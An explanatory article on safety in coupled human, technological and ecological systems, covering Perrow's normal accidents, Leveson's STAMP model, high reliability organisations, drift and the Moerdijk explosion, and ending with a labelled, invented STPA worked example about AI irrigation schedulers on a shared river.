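# Safety of Coupled Human, Technological and Ecological Systems

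## What does it mean for a whole system to be safe?

A coupled system is a set of people, technologies and ecosystems whose behaviour depends on one another. An electricity grid is one, if we count its operators, its customers and the rivers that cool its power stations. A fishery, with its boats, quotas and fish, is another. The study of safety in such systems draws on engineering, ecology and research on organisations. It starts from the idea that serious harm can come from how parts interact, even when every part works as intended. AI models now do some of the work in these systems, so the same questions apply to them.

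In a small example from Washington State, in the north-west of the United States, a local car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When drivers parked on a ferry and switched off their engines, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars away at the other shore. Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell this story in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis. No component of the cars had failed, and the device worked exactly as its makers intended.

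In the handbook's version, the whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. In May 2017 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported a milder disruption that was probably the same episode. Three cars from ReachNow, BMW's car-sharing service, got stuck on a Saturday evening, and two needed a tow. ReachNow advised customers taking a ferry to leave a door unlocked. In 2020 the problem recurred with cars from another company, GIG. Its device switched on when a driver left the car unlocked with the ignition off, so following ReachNow's advice would have triggered it. Because of the pandemic, the ferries were asking drivers to stay in their cars. One driver did so without locking the doors and could not restart his car. A deckhand told GeekWire that the man made the crossing three times while on the phone to customer service, and that his car kept 15 or 20 others from boarding.

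No test of the device against its specification would have exposed the problem. It is fair to blame the specification, since anyone who rents out cars in Seattle should think of ferries. The deckhand said of the programmers that "there's things happening that they can't imagine".

### The basic terms

Leveson and Thomas define a *system* as a set of components that act together as a whole to achieve a common goal. They stress that a system is an abstraction that the analyst chooses. An airline sees an airport as check-in desks, ramps and taxiways, while a shopkeeper in the terminal sees shops and customers. The *boundary* separates the system from its environment. They advise drawing it around the parts that the designers have some control over.

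A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death, a blackout or a polluted river. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. At a nuclear power station, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the distance to the nearest city and on the wind, which the station's engineers cannot control. A *safety constraint* is a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to avoid the hazard. On the ferry, the loss is the loss of transport, the hazard is a car that nobody can move when the boat docks, and the constraint is that every car on deck must be able to leave on arrival. The constraint deliberately does not mention anti-theft devices, so it also covers other causes, such as a flat battery. It leaves open whether the rental company, the ferry crew or a tow truck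 on the quay will satisfy it.

In engineering, *feedback* is information about the state of a process that returns to its controller, as when a thermostat receives the temperature of the room. People also use the word for any loop in which an effect changes its own cause. *Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one part changes another. It is tight when the link has so little slack or delay that a problem spreads before anyone can intervene, as when a car breaks down in a single lane and blocks every car behind it.

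Safety is an *emergent property* of a system, meaning that it comes from how the parts interact and cannot be determined by examining any part alone. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. If each airline flew whatever schedule suited it best, they might all try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. An engineer cannot tell whether aircraft are a safe distance apart by inspecting one of them, however thoroughly.

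### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the chance that a part meets its specification over a given time under given conditions. Engineers have often used it as a stand-in for safety. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that neither implies the other.

Her main case is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. Sensors on its legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the onboard software could cut the descent engines at once. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software registered these signals as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and software both met their requirements. Better workmanship on either would not have saved the probe, because the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

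Old railway signals show the opposite case, an unreliable part in a safe system. A cable worked the semaphore arm, and a weight pulled the arm to STOP if the cable broke. A broken cable delayed trains but did not cause a collision. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. Reliability still matters, but safety depends on gravity pulling the weight instead of on a cable that wears out.

Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, like a chemical plant that turns out its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

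### When the risks of the parts add up

Taking things apart is often the right way to understand them. An engineer can find the weight of a machine by adding up the weights of its pieces. Traditional risk analysis treats failure in a similar way, estimating a probability for each component and then combining the estimates. If a system needs all of its *n* parts, and part *i* works with probability R*ᵢ*, the whole works with probability R₁ × R₂ × … × R*ₙ*. If either of two pumps is enough, and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of losing both is *p*². If *p* were one in 100, for example, that chance would be one in 10,000.

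Multiplying the two pumps' chances of failure gives the chance of losing both only if the failure of one leaves the other's chances unchanged. Suppose both draw water from the same canal, and the canal clogs one time in 200. The chance of losing both pumps is then at least one in 200, however reliable the pumps are. That is fifty times the estimate.

The parts of a safe system must operate independently, but that assumption can easily be wrong. The maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke, but the malfunction that produced the smoke also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move and the smoke did not clear properly.

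For separate tests to be enough, the parts must also behave the same way alone as they do together. Leveson and Thomas report a case from the University of Graz in Austria, where the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of an aircraft's nose as it comes to a stop, and without that cue the pilots braked harder and for longer. A bench test of the pedals would have found nothing wrong.

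Feedback between the parts also prevents analysts from calculating a system's risk by combining the risks of its parts. If A changes B and B then changes A, neither has a fixed probability of failure to multiply. Leveson and Thomas add that this kind of calculation works only if analysts can study the interactions two at a time. The GIG car is a case where they cannot. Its device caused little trouble on a city street, the rule about staying in the car did not harm other drivers, and a narrow lane is fine for a car that starts. The blockage happened only because the device, the rule and the narrow lane were combined.

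Engineers first devised the methods for electromechanical machines, which met these conditions, or nearly did. Software and people meet them least well. A worn bearing fails at random, at a rate that an engineer can measure over many bearings, but a program with a flawed requirement produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur.

### Where the ideas came from

Treating people and machines as one system goes back to research in British coal mines. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published a study of the mechanised "longwall" method of mining. Small teams had previously done the whole job at their own pace. The longwall method divided the work among shifts of specialists, so a shift that fell behind delayed the next one. The Tavistock researchers concluded that managers should design the machinery and the organisation of work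 together. They used the term *socio-technical system* for the people, organisations, rules and machines that together do a job.

Aerospace engineers reached a similar position while building the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. These systems were too intricate to design informally, and projects ran late or missed their goals. The engineers turned to system theory, which treats a system as a whole with properties of its own. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had helped to found the theory, and Leveson later based STAMP, her model of how accidents happen, on it.

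In 1973, the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling proposed that the important property of an ecosystem is often its resilience, or how large a disturbance it can take before shifting to a different stable state. Others extended the idea to *social-ecological systems*, each made up of people and the ecosystems they use and change.

These traditions are not fully compatible. The handbook recommends system theory for things that people design. It recommends complexity theory, a later offshoot that studies order without a designer, for the weather or an unplanned community. A coupled system contains both kinds of thing, so it is reasonable to ask whether a method developed for missiles also applies to organisms such as jellyfish.

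### Why ecosystems belong inside the boundary

Gravelines, on the northern coast of France, is one of the country's largest nuclear power stations. It has six 900-megawatt reactors and takes its cooling water from a canal connected to the North Sea. In August 2025 jellyfish blocked its filters and the entire plant went offline. Another swarm arrived on 10 August 2026. *Jellyfish-hit French nuclear plant shuts down three reactors* (Crellin, 2026) reported that the operator, EDF, had shut three reactors and cut a fourth to half power. Later that month new swarms stopped two reactors and slowed two others, according to *Méduses à la centrale nucléaire de Gravelines* (Boursorama, 2026).

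Whether the shutdown on 10 August counts as safe depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary and which losses the analyst counts. EDF said that the shutdown had no effect on the safety of the plant, its staff or the environment, and stopping is the fail-safe response for a reactor. But Farhat (2026), in *Jellyfish swarms knock out 3.2 gigawatts of French nuclear power*, noted that the grid lost this capacity just as extreme heat was raising demand. The heat had also forced EDF to cut output at river stations, where the water was too warm to cool the reactors without environmental damage.

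By Leveson and Thomas's test, EDF's partial control over the jellyfish swarms is a reason to move the system boundary outwards to include them. Cameras now watch the plant's intake, a fishing organisation and a sea rescue organisation look out for swarms, and boats trawl the jellyfish to thin them out before they reach the plant. If EDF had no control over the swarms, an analyst could treat them as a disturbance from the environment, like a bird in a jet engine.

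Power stations may also attract jellyfish by discharging warm water. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution characteristics of medusozoans (Cnidaria) related to environmental factors*, cite earlier work in which warm outfalls attracted large jellyfish. This would create a feedback loop in which a plant warms the sea and draws in the jellyfish that then stop it. The team's own survey gives the idea little support. They analysed DNA in 32 water samples from around the Fangchenggang nuclear plant in southern China and found no significant difference between zones, though a survey of that size could easily miss one.

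News reports usually start the chain earlier, with warming seas that cause jellyfish to multiply, but the evidence for this link is weaker than the reports suggest. In a laboratory experiment that Su and colleagues cite, moon jellyfish polyps, the stage that lives attached to a surface, produced twice as many young at 25°C as at 20°C. This result doesn't establish that warming causes blooms in the open sea. Pitt, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *Claims That Anthropogenic Stressors Facilitate Jellyfish Blooms Have Been Amplified*, checked the citations behind such claims and found that robust evidence "appears scarce". *The Effects of Temperature on the Growth, Survival, and Feeding*, a 2026 study of one jellyfish species, still describes the link between sea warming and blooms as poorly understood.

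The evidence linking swarms to shutdowns is much stronger. According to Su and colleagues, jellyfish and their relatives account for 59% of the blockages that marine organisms have caused since 1980. *Typical Marine Ecological Disasters in China Attributed to Marine Organisms* records that in 2008 a blocked filter at a power station in Qinhuangdao shut down a unit and threatened the power supply to Olympic venues.

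On the rivers, the ecosystem is at risk. The limit on how far a power station may heat the water is a safety constraint that protects the river, and electricity users bear the burden of it in a heatwave. An analyst who left out the river would see only an underperforming power station.

### An AI model as one component

Dobbe (2022) applies this way of thinking to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He defines an AI system as technical components, human agents and institutions together, and argues that a safety analysis has to extend beyond the model. In predictive policing, one of his examples, developers can test a crime-prediction model for bias and correct its outputs. But if officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, their discretion will still lead to more arrests there, and developers may then retrain the model on those arrests. They would miss this feedback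 loop if they examined only the model.

Dobbe also advises designers to expect models to fail and to examine closely what happens next, which is the reasoning behind the railway signal. AI safety researchers disagree about how far this reasoning should displace work on the model's behaviour.

Suppose EDF used an image-recognition model to monitor the cameras at Gravelines. Its reliability would be the share of swarms it detected at a given rate of false alarms. Even if it detected every swarm, whether the power stayed on would also depend on how quickly the alarm reached the fishing boats that thin the swarms, whether the boats could put to sea that day, whether the crews still responded after a month of false alarms, and how much spare capacity the grid had.

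## Why do accidents happen when every part works as designed?

An accident at a chemical plant in England can't be explained by a broken part or a person's mistake, the causes investigators have traditionally looked for. A computer at the plant controlled both the catalyst going into a reactor and the water that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

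Leveson (2004) retells this case in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. The chemical safety expert Trevor Kletz described it in 1982. The computer did exactly what its designers had specified. Researchers disagree about why such accidents happen. Charles Perrow blamed the structure of certain technologies and Leveson blames inadequate control, while Jens Rasmussen and Diane Vaughan studied how ordinary work changes over the years. Their advice also differs and sometimes conflicts.

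### Normal accidents

Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where over half of a reactor's core melted. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made things worse. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

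Charles Perrow used the term *system accident* for one in which two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that such accidents are "normal" for some systems, meaning that they are rare but inescapable. These systems combine tight coupling with *interactive complexity*, which means that their parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot quickly understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can cause trouble somewhere unexpected. On an assembly line, which Perrow called linear, a fault in the middle affects only the later steps.

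He placed industries on a chart according to the two properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected system accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so another teacher can stand in for an absent one. Engineers cannot always stop a dam from failing, because it is tightly coupled, but they can understand why it fails.

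He also argued that safety devices can make these systems more dangerous, because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest. For example, according to Touran (2022), engineers installed a piece of zirconium in Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan, in 1959 to limit the damage from a complete loss of coolant. A segment broke off and blocked the coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted on 5 October 1966. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, the segment blocked about 97% of the flow through those assemblies. Workers restarted the reactor several years later, although Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the accident permanently disabled it.

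Perrow concluded that society should abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Redesign can reduce efficiency. He noted that Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He did not count the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. His definition also requires something to fail, so the English reactor and the Mars Polar Lander fit it poorly. Leveson, however, uses the term "system accident" whether or not something failed.

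### Is the theory testable?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the industries in Perrow's tight and complex quadrant do not have the worst safety records, although one might expect them to if he was right. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which is lower on his chart, has historically been very dangerous.

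Perrow answered that his theory covers only system accidents, which are rare even where they are inevitable, and that most mining accidents come from the failure of a component. But this answer makes it hard to say what evidence would count against him. A long safe record could be luck, and a disaster that does not fit the theory could be classed as a component failure. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents. He called this a "possible circularity" and said that testing the scheme would need new cases and more rigorous concepts.

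Perrow's chart lists chemical plants among the riskiest systems, which weakens the critics' use of refineries and chemical plants as examples of dangerous systems in a supposedly safe manufacturing quadrant. Their better objection is that complexity and coupling are properties of a design, and designs vary within an industry. Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled, but according to Leveson and her co-authors, spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also insist on comparing systems with similar hazards. Even a complex bakery is safer than a refinery, mainly because dough doesn't explode. Researchers could test the theory by scoring individual designs before looking up their accident records.

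### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson agrees that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but not that they make them inevitable. In her STAMP model, a loss occurs when the system does not adequately enforce a safety constraint, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that.

The basic unit of STAMP is the control loop. A *controller*, which may be a person or a program, has a *process model* that represents the current state of the thing it controls. It uses this model to choose a *control action*, such as opening a valve. Feedback from sensors then updates the model.

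The loop can fail at any of these points. At the English plant, the rule for choosing an action was wrong because freezing the controls is dangerous in the middle of a reaction. On the Mars Polar Lander, the process model was wrong, since the software registered a landing that had not happened. Feedback can be missing, false or late, and a valve can jam after a correct command. When two controllers share a process, each may leave a task to the other, or they may give conflicting commands.

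A wrong process model also contributed to the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart labelled it R, so he typed R into the flight computer. In the computer, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, the airline's training, the computer's display and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each explanation is logically complete, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can blame the pilot and look no further.

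Controllers are themselves controlled, since operators answer to managers, managers to company leaders, and companies to regulators and legislators. Each level limits the behaviour of the level below through policies, standards and budgets, and receives feedback through incident reports, audits and inspections. The same faults can therefore occur at every level. For example, a health minister who receives no reports of bad water may believe that a town's supply is safe.

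### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses the Dutch Safety Board's report to analyse the accident with STAMP.

Shell had briefly shut the unit down to replace the catalyst pellets. To restart it, the operators warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. The ethylbenzene unexpectedly reacted with the pellets, giving off gas and raising the pressure.

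The gas should have escaped to the flare, the tower where a plant burns off waste gas. But the liquid in a separation vessel had also risen above its limit, so an automatic device closed the outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas. The operators kept heating the reactor, which produced more gas, until the pressure was rising too fast for the relief devices to control. The reactor exploded, and the pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite. During the fire, nobody could immediately reach three containment valves that had to be closed by hand.

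With hindsight, the operators did much of this themselves. They added heat when the reactor was already too hot, did not respond to alarms and did not use the manual trip switches. They acted this way because their process model led them to expect alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, and to think that the reactor was warming too slowly. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect hotspots. Shell had configured the control software for normal running, so the software gave them little or no help with a restart and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe.

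Management had not trained the operators for a start-up, and the operators lacked the qualifications that the site's own safety report required. Operators without the necessary experience had written the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. The instructions left out the nitrogen flow because both operators and designers thought it was not critical.

Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and this had once been true. Scientists had tested the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. The change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion.

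Dutch regulators left companies to identify their own shortcomings, partly because they lacked resources. At annual inspections, they checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper and made a few spot checks to see whether anyone used them. They either did not notice or did not react when Shell departed from its own safety management system.

Leveson is right that the protective devices at Moerdijk did not fail, but Shell did not properly follow its procedure for managing change, so not everything worked as intended. She acknowledges that some of her explanations of management's decisions are guesswork, because the accident report contains little about why managers made those decisions.

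Moerdijk would probably not count as a system accident by the standard Perrow applied to Bhopal, since repeating the catalyst test could have prevented it. Leveson's approach leads to a specific precaution, a routine check for changes in the catalyst. But STAMP is hard to refute in its own way. An analyst can describe almost any loss as inadequate control, so no accident is likely to count against the model. STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP, is meant to find hazards in advance, so a fairer test is whether people who use it find hazards that others miss.

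### How safe practice drifts

No one at Moerdijk decided to make the plant less safe. Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, thought this was typical of major accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured work as moving around in a space with three boundaries: the points at which the business fails, the workload becomes unacceptable, and the work stops being safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. As people vary how they do their jobs from day to day, they discover which short cuts save effort.

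Multiple layers of protection can hide this movement. When a plant has several defences, a breach of one has no visible effect, so the defences tend to decay together without warning. Whether one person's short cut is safe then depends on short cuts others have taken elsewhere.

Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized after leaving Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment that increased the load, truck companies routinely sent overweight vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the docking procedure was different, and put the crew under time pressure. The people who made these decisions worked in separate departments and organisations, and none of them could see how all the decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that if one event had not triggered such an accident, another very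 likely would have.

Vaughan, an American sociologist, described a different kind of drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through it. Gas had also damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Engineers had analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights had continued. Each safe return made similar damage look more normal. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, and she stressed that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules.

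The joint had a second O-ring as a backup, and Leveson and her co-authors argue that it made the launch decision worse. It convinced managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the primary ring failed. But the primary ring's failure made the second ring fail too.

The two accounts suggest looking for different evidence. In Rasmussen's, people may not know they are near the boundary, so an inspector should compare daily practice with what the design assumed. In Vaughan's, people notice the warning signs and formally accept them, so the evidence is in the paperwork. For example, Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, for a total of just over 4,000 critical components. The waivers allowed flights despite unresolved problems.

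The evidence for drift comes mostly from organisations that had a disaster. Perrow complained that investigators who find two conditions after an accident blame them without visiting plants that had both conditions but no accident. His complaint also applies to drift, because many organisations may drift for years and then correct themselves. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a simulation study, reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described. This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

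### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite approach and studied hazardous organisations that had few accidents, which they called *high reliability organisations*. Their cases included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged flight operations at sea to be the most extreme activity they had studied.

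The team was surprised to find that daily work on the ship was flexible despite its steep formal hierarchy. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing, and at least three people helped set the gear that stops a landing aircraft. From cases like these, the researchers concluded that training, duplicate checks, constant attention to small problems and respect for what front-line workers know can prevent the accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

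Naval aviation has become safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 US Navy aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these totals aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew, and they don't separate the effect of good organisation from that of better equipment, such as angled flight decks and mirror landing systems.

Leveson and her co-authors argue that the Berkeley cases support Perrow more than they refute him, because the systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft, or cancel flying in bad weather. The critics also quote Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who wrote in 1991 that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is true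 of few high-risk industries. However, the 1987 carrier study describes operations so complex that no one could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. Both descriptions can be true if the crew collectively has knowledge that no single member has, so the quotation does not settle whether a carrier is complex in Perrow's sense.

The researchers' choice of cases is also a problem, because if they study only organisations with good records, they cannot tell whether the practices they observe caused those records. The "high reliability" label can also be unstable. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, discussed a US submarine that hit a Japanese fishing boat after crew members did not question their commander. It concluded that the submarine had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If an organisation loses the label as soon as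 it has an accident, the theory is as hard to refute as Perrow's.

Leveson and her co-authors give one clear example of success from putting safety first. SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to keep submarines from flooding, had gone 45 years without losing a vessel to hull failure. They caution that its goal is narrow and that the Navy faces no commercial competition.

### Where the advice conflicts

Researchers disagree about whether adding a backup device makes a plant safer. High-reliability researchers would generally approve, while Perrow would worry that the device could create new interactions. Leveson and her colleagues say it depends on the cause of the danger. A backup helps against random failures in a loosely coupled system, but not against a flaw in the design. At Moerdijk, a second copy of the device that closed the gas outlet would also have closed it. Leveson and her colleagues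 would rather remove the hazard, for instance by using a harmless material, or prevent mistakes with connectors that fit only one way. Rasmussen warned that people tend to use up any extra safety margin. He preferred to show them where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise working near it.

They also disagree about who should decide in an emergency. Perrow thought tight coupling and unexpected interactions make conflicting demands, because the first calls for fast central control while often only the operators on the spot can make sense of the second. The Berkeley researchers favoured letting front-line operators decide. Leveson and her co-authors accept this where one choice is almost always safe, as when a sailor on an aircraft carrier aborts a landing over an empty sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from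 a crossing runway, and there have been such near misses. The pilot cannot see the whole situation, so the airport has to change its procedures or its runways.

In Rasmussen's model, the pressure to save money pushes work towards danger. But when Leveson and her co-authors modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, they found that rushing development would seriously harm safety and, because of extra rework, shorten the schedule by less than 2%. Attending to safety early improved both schedule and budget. This was a simulation, but it suggests that some of the pressure comes from managers misjudging what a short cut will save.

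Finally, each of them would interpret a long record without a disaster differently. A high reliability researcher would see it as a sign of good practice. Perrow put more weight on luck, citing a US government count of 17 chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal if the wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby had been different. Rasmussen and Vaughan would ask whether the record had made people less careful. Leveson would check whether the assumptions behind the design still held, starting with anything that had changed since the last test.

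## How do you analyse the hazards of a whole system?

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards before an accident. It applies Leveson's idea that losses come from inadequate control, and engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use it widely. An analyst first states the losses and hazards, then models who controls what, lists the commands that could be dangerous, and explains how each could come about. Leveson and Thomas advise starting before a detailed design exists and returning to earlier steps whenever a later one reveals new information.

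The steps are easiest to follow on a small case. The one used here is invented, and so are its numbers.

A river brings 20 cubic metres of water a second into a farming valley, and at least 5 must stay in the channel for its fish and plants. A hundred farms pump from the river, each with a permit from the basin authority to draw up to 0.18 cubic metres a second. On each farm, an AI scheduler decides when and how much to irrigate. The farms normally draw 0.12 each, or 12 in all, which leaves 8 in the river. All the schedulers use a forecast from the same supplier. One week the forecast wrongly predicts hot, dry weather, and every scheduler raises its draw to 0.16. The farms now take 16 and leave 4, which is too little for the fish and plants, even though no scheduler has failed and every farm is within its permit.

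### Step one: losses and hazards

The people with a stake in the valley begin by saying which outcomes they could not accept. Suppose they name two losses:

- L1: fish and other river life die.
- L2: the farmers lose their crops.

The analyst then looks for states of the valley that could lead to these losses:

- H1: less than 5 cubic metres a second stays in the river (L1).
- H2: the crops get too little water to survive (L2).
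- H3: the river drops so fast that fish are left stranded in side channels (L1).

Leveson and Thomas say a hazard must be a state of the whole system that somebody inside the boundary can do something about. A drought doesn't qualify, because nobody in the valley controls the rain. "A scheduler pumps too much" doesn't qualify either, because it names a cause, and an analyst who names causes this early tends to overlook others. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, and they ban the word "unsafe" from it because the list is supposed to define that word.

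The opposite of each hazard is a safety constraint. Here, at least 5 cubic metres of water a second must stay in the river. If the flow drops below that, a second constraint requires somebody to detect the drop and restore the flow before the fish die. As in the ferry example, the constraints don't specify how to meet them.

The first constraint reveals a problem with the permits. When 20 comes in, the farms can safely take 15 in total, or 0.15 each on average, but their permits add up to 18. If every farm used its full permit, the river would keep only 2, regardless of the forecast. The river has been protected only because farmers haven't used their full permits.

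The constraints can also conflict in a dry year. If the river brought 15 and the crops needed 12, either the fish or the crops would get too little water. STPA does not determine which should take priority, but the people concerned can rank their losses in advance.

### Step two: the control structure

Next the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram with the controllers that have most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down stand for commands and arrows pointing up for feedback. As a table, the valley looks like this:

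| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin authority | Farmers | Issues permits, orders cuts | A river gauge upstream of the farms, monthly meter readings |
| Farmers | Schedulers | Set crop targets, override the scheduler | A daily summary |
| Schedulers | Pumps and fields | Start and stop pumping, set the rate | Soil moisture, pump meters |

The table omits the forecast supplier because it doesn't control anything in the handbook's sense. The handbook defines control as pursuing a goal with some authority over whoever receives the command. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic controllers respond, but does not control them. Likewise, the supplier only provides information, even though its forecast affects a hundred pumps at once, so the analyst draws it as a sideways arrow into the schedulers. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about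 who controls whom rarely affect the result, because the analyst finds in a later step what was missed in an earlier one.

Drawing the structure can expose flaws before any further analysis. In the valley, the gauge is above the farms, so it reads 20 no matter how much they pump. The schedulers receive no information about the river or one another. Nobody knows how much the farms have pumped in total until the meter readings come in at the end of the month.

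The handbook recommends grouping similar controllers to keep the diagram manageable, for example by drawing two or three pilots as one flight crew. In the valley, an analyst who draws a single farm and imagines 99 copies of it will find nothing wrong, because one farm on its full permit takes less than 1% of the river. The analyst will find H1 only if the box represents all the schedulers together and the control action is their total draw. An experienced analyst would probably see this, but the four steps don't require drawing it that way.

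### Step three: unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for the wrong length of time. The analyst checks every control action in the structure for all four types. The table shows this for two control actions.

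| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedulers draw water | They draw nothing while the soil is too dry for the crop to survive (H2) | Together they draw more than 15 while the river brings 20 (H1) | They all start pumping in the same minute (H3) | They go on drawing 12 after the river's inflow has fallen to 16 (H1) |
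| Authority orders a cut | It orders no cut while the river is below 5 (H1) | It orders a cut while the river has water to spare and crops are wilting (H2) | Its order comes days after the river fell below 5 (H1) | It lifts the cut before the river has recovered (H1) |

The invented week appears in the "given" column of the first row. The schedulers' job is to draw water, which is dangerous only in certain contexts, so each entry has to state the context. The context must be the real condition of the river, not what a controller believes about it. Beliefs enter the analysis at step four, as causes.

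Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry about drawing more than 15, even if the authority can always order a cut. STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes that a safeguard may fail when it is needed.

The analyst then inverts each entry to get a constraint on one controller. For example, the schedulers together must not draw more than the river's inflow minus 5. As designed, no scheduler can meet this constraint, because none of them has information on the inflow or on what the other farms are taking.

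### Step four: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst asks why an unsafe control action would happen and how a correct command could go wrong on its way to the pumps. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, its rule for choosing actions is wrong, another controller gave it a bad instruction, or its process model is wrong. In the handbook's worked example of automatic aircraft brakes, the wheels can lock during a skid, so the measured wheel speed is briefly zero. The brake computer may then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake.

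For the valley, an analyst might write these scenarios:

1. The forecast is wrong. Every scheduler's process model then contains the same dry week, and every farm draws 0.16. The handbook requires the analyst to continue until the wrong information has an explanation. Perhaps the supplier lost a weather station and filled the gap with last year's data.
2. The forecast is right. The week really is hot, every crop really needs 0.16, and the river still keeps only 4.
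3. The schedulers' rule is wrong. It treats the permit as the only upper limit, and the permits add up to too much.
4. The authority orders no cut because its upstream gauge reads 20.
5. The authority orders a cut by email at night, and the schedulers go on pumping until the farmers wake up.

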